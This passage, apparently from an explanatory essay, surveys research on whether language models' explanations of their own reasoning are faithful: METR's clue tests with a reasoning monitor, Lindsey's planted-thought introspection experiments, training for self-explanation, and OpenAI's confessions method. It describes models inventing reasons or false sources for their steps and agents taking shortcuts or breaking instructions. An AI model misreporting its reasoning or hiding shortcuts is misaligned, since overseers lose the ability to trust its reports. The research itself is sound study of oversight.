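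When a clue was too hard to use without writing out the steps, the model's reasoning was almost always informative. In 21,272 such runs, METR found three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had another model read the reasoning without the clue and decide whether there had been one. It recognized 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't.

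METR's standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. In one of its made-up examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the model includes every step, even though it gives a false source for them. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt because models otherwise tended to ignore the clues.

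Even so, the result helps explain why the other findings differ so much. When a model has to write out the steps to reach an answer, the text helps produce that answer, as SHRDLU's goals helped produce the hand's movements. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 before it wrote anything about carrying the 1, so that text could not have contributed to the sum. An explanation that a model writes afterward is generally more doubtful than steps it had to write out to do the task.

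### Can a model notice its own state?

An explanation given afterward could still be faithful if the model can detect something about its earlier activity. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the activity and asking the model about it. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capitals and subtracted those for a comparison text to get a pattern for "all caps". Lindsey then planted this as a thought by adding the pattern to the network while the model was doing something else.

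Lindsey told the models that this might happen and asked whether they noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the planted concept and named it only about 20% of the time. In the "all caps" case, the reply mentioned loudness or shouting. In 100 trials without a planted concept, the production models never reported one. Their reports must therefore have depended on their internal state, and there was no such evidence for the account of carrying the 1. But Lindsey warns that the details the models added, such as how the thought felt, may be invented.

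Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question put to SHRDLU. Lindsey forced a model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had planted the concept of bread in the activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Planting the concept after the word did not have this effect.

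The model seems to have checked something like an earlier intention, which is the closest thing in these experiments to following a reason link. But the check indicated at most that the word was the model's own, and the model made up the reason it gave for the word.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar split when they repeated the planted-thought test on large open models. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened but not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". SHRDLU could hardly have shown this split, because it stored the fact that it had acted and what it had done in the same event.

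### Training models to explain themselves

Extra training might make a model's explanations match what happens inside it, even if ordinary training doesn't. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its internal workings, and whether it has "privileged access" to them, meaning it can describe them better than a different model trained to do the same.

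Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a certain part of the input were missing. They could check its replies by removing that part and asking the original question again. For example, if the model chose A with a hint and B without it, the correct reply was that its answer would change to B.

The training examples described how the model behaved before training. Because training changes behavior, the model might learn to describe its old behavior. The researchers reduced the change by also training the model to keep answering as before. Where the old and new behavior still differed, the explanations matched the new behavior more often, in 79% of cases for exam questions with hints, 82% for judgments of people's conduct, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the training to keep behavior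 stable, the explanations matched the old behavior better.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question into another at many points in the network. The copies that changed the model's answer most also tended to change its explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the stabilizing step. The model trained with that step therefore seems to explain its answer with some of the same machinery that produces it. This link is learned, and it is much looser than the one Winograd built by putting MEMORY and MEMOREND inside the theorems.

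But the question names the part of the input that might have mattered, so the model only has to predict what would happen without it. Someone who asks "why?" usually wants to know which part mattered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026) reports that training raised the correlation between the influence that models predicted and the actual influence from near zero to over 0.66. However, when the same models had to explain their decisions, even with a direct request, they still struggled to mention the factors they had correctly identified.

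OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a method for training a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. Such a report is mainly about what the model did, and for an agent, a log could confirm part of it.

None of these experiments follows an agent through a long task and checks the reason it gives for each action, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. But the question Guo and colleagues used would suit an agent well. Someone could ask the agent that deleted the file whether it would have done so if the file had been up to date, then run the task again with an up-to-date file to check the answer.
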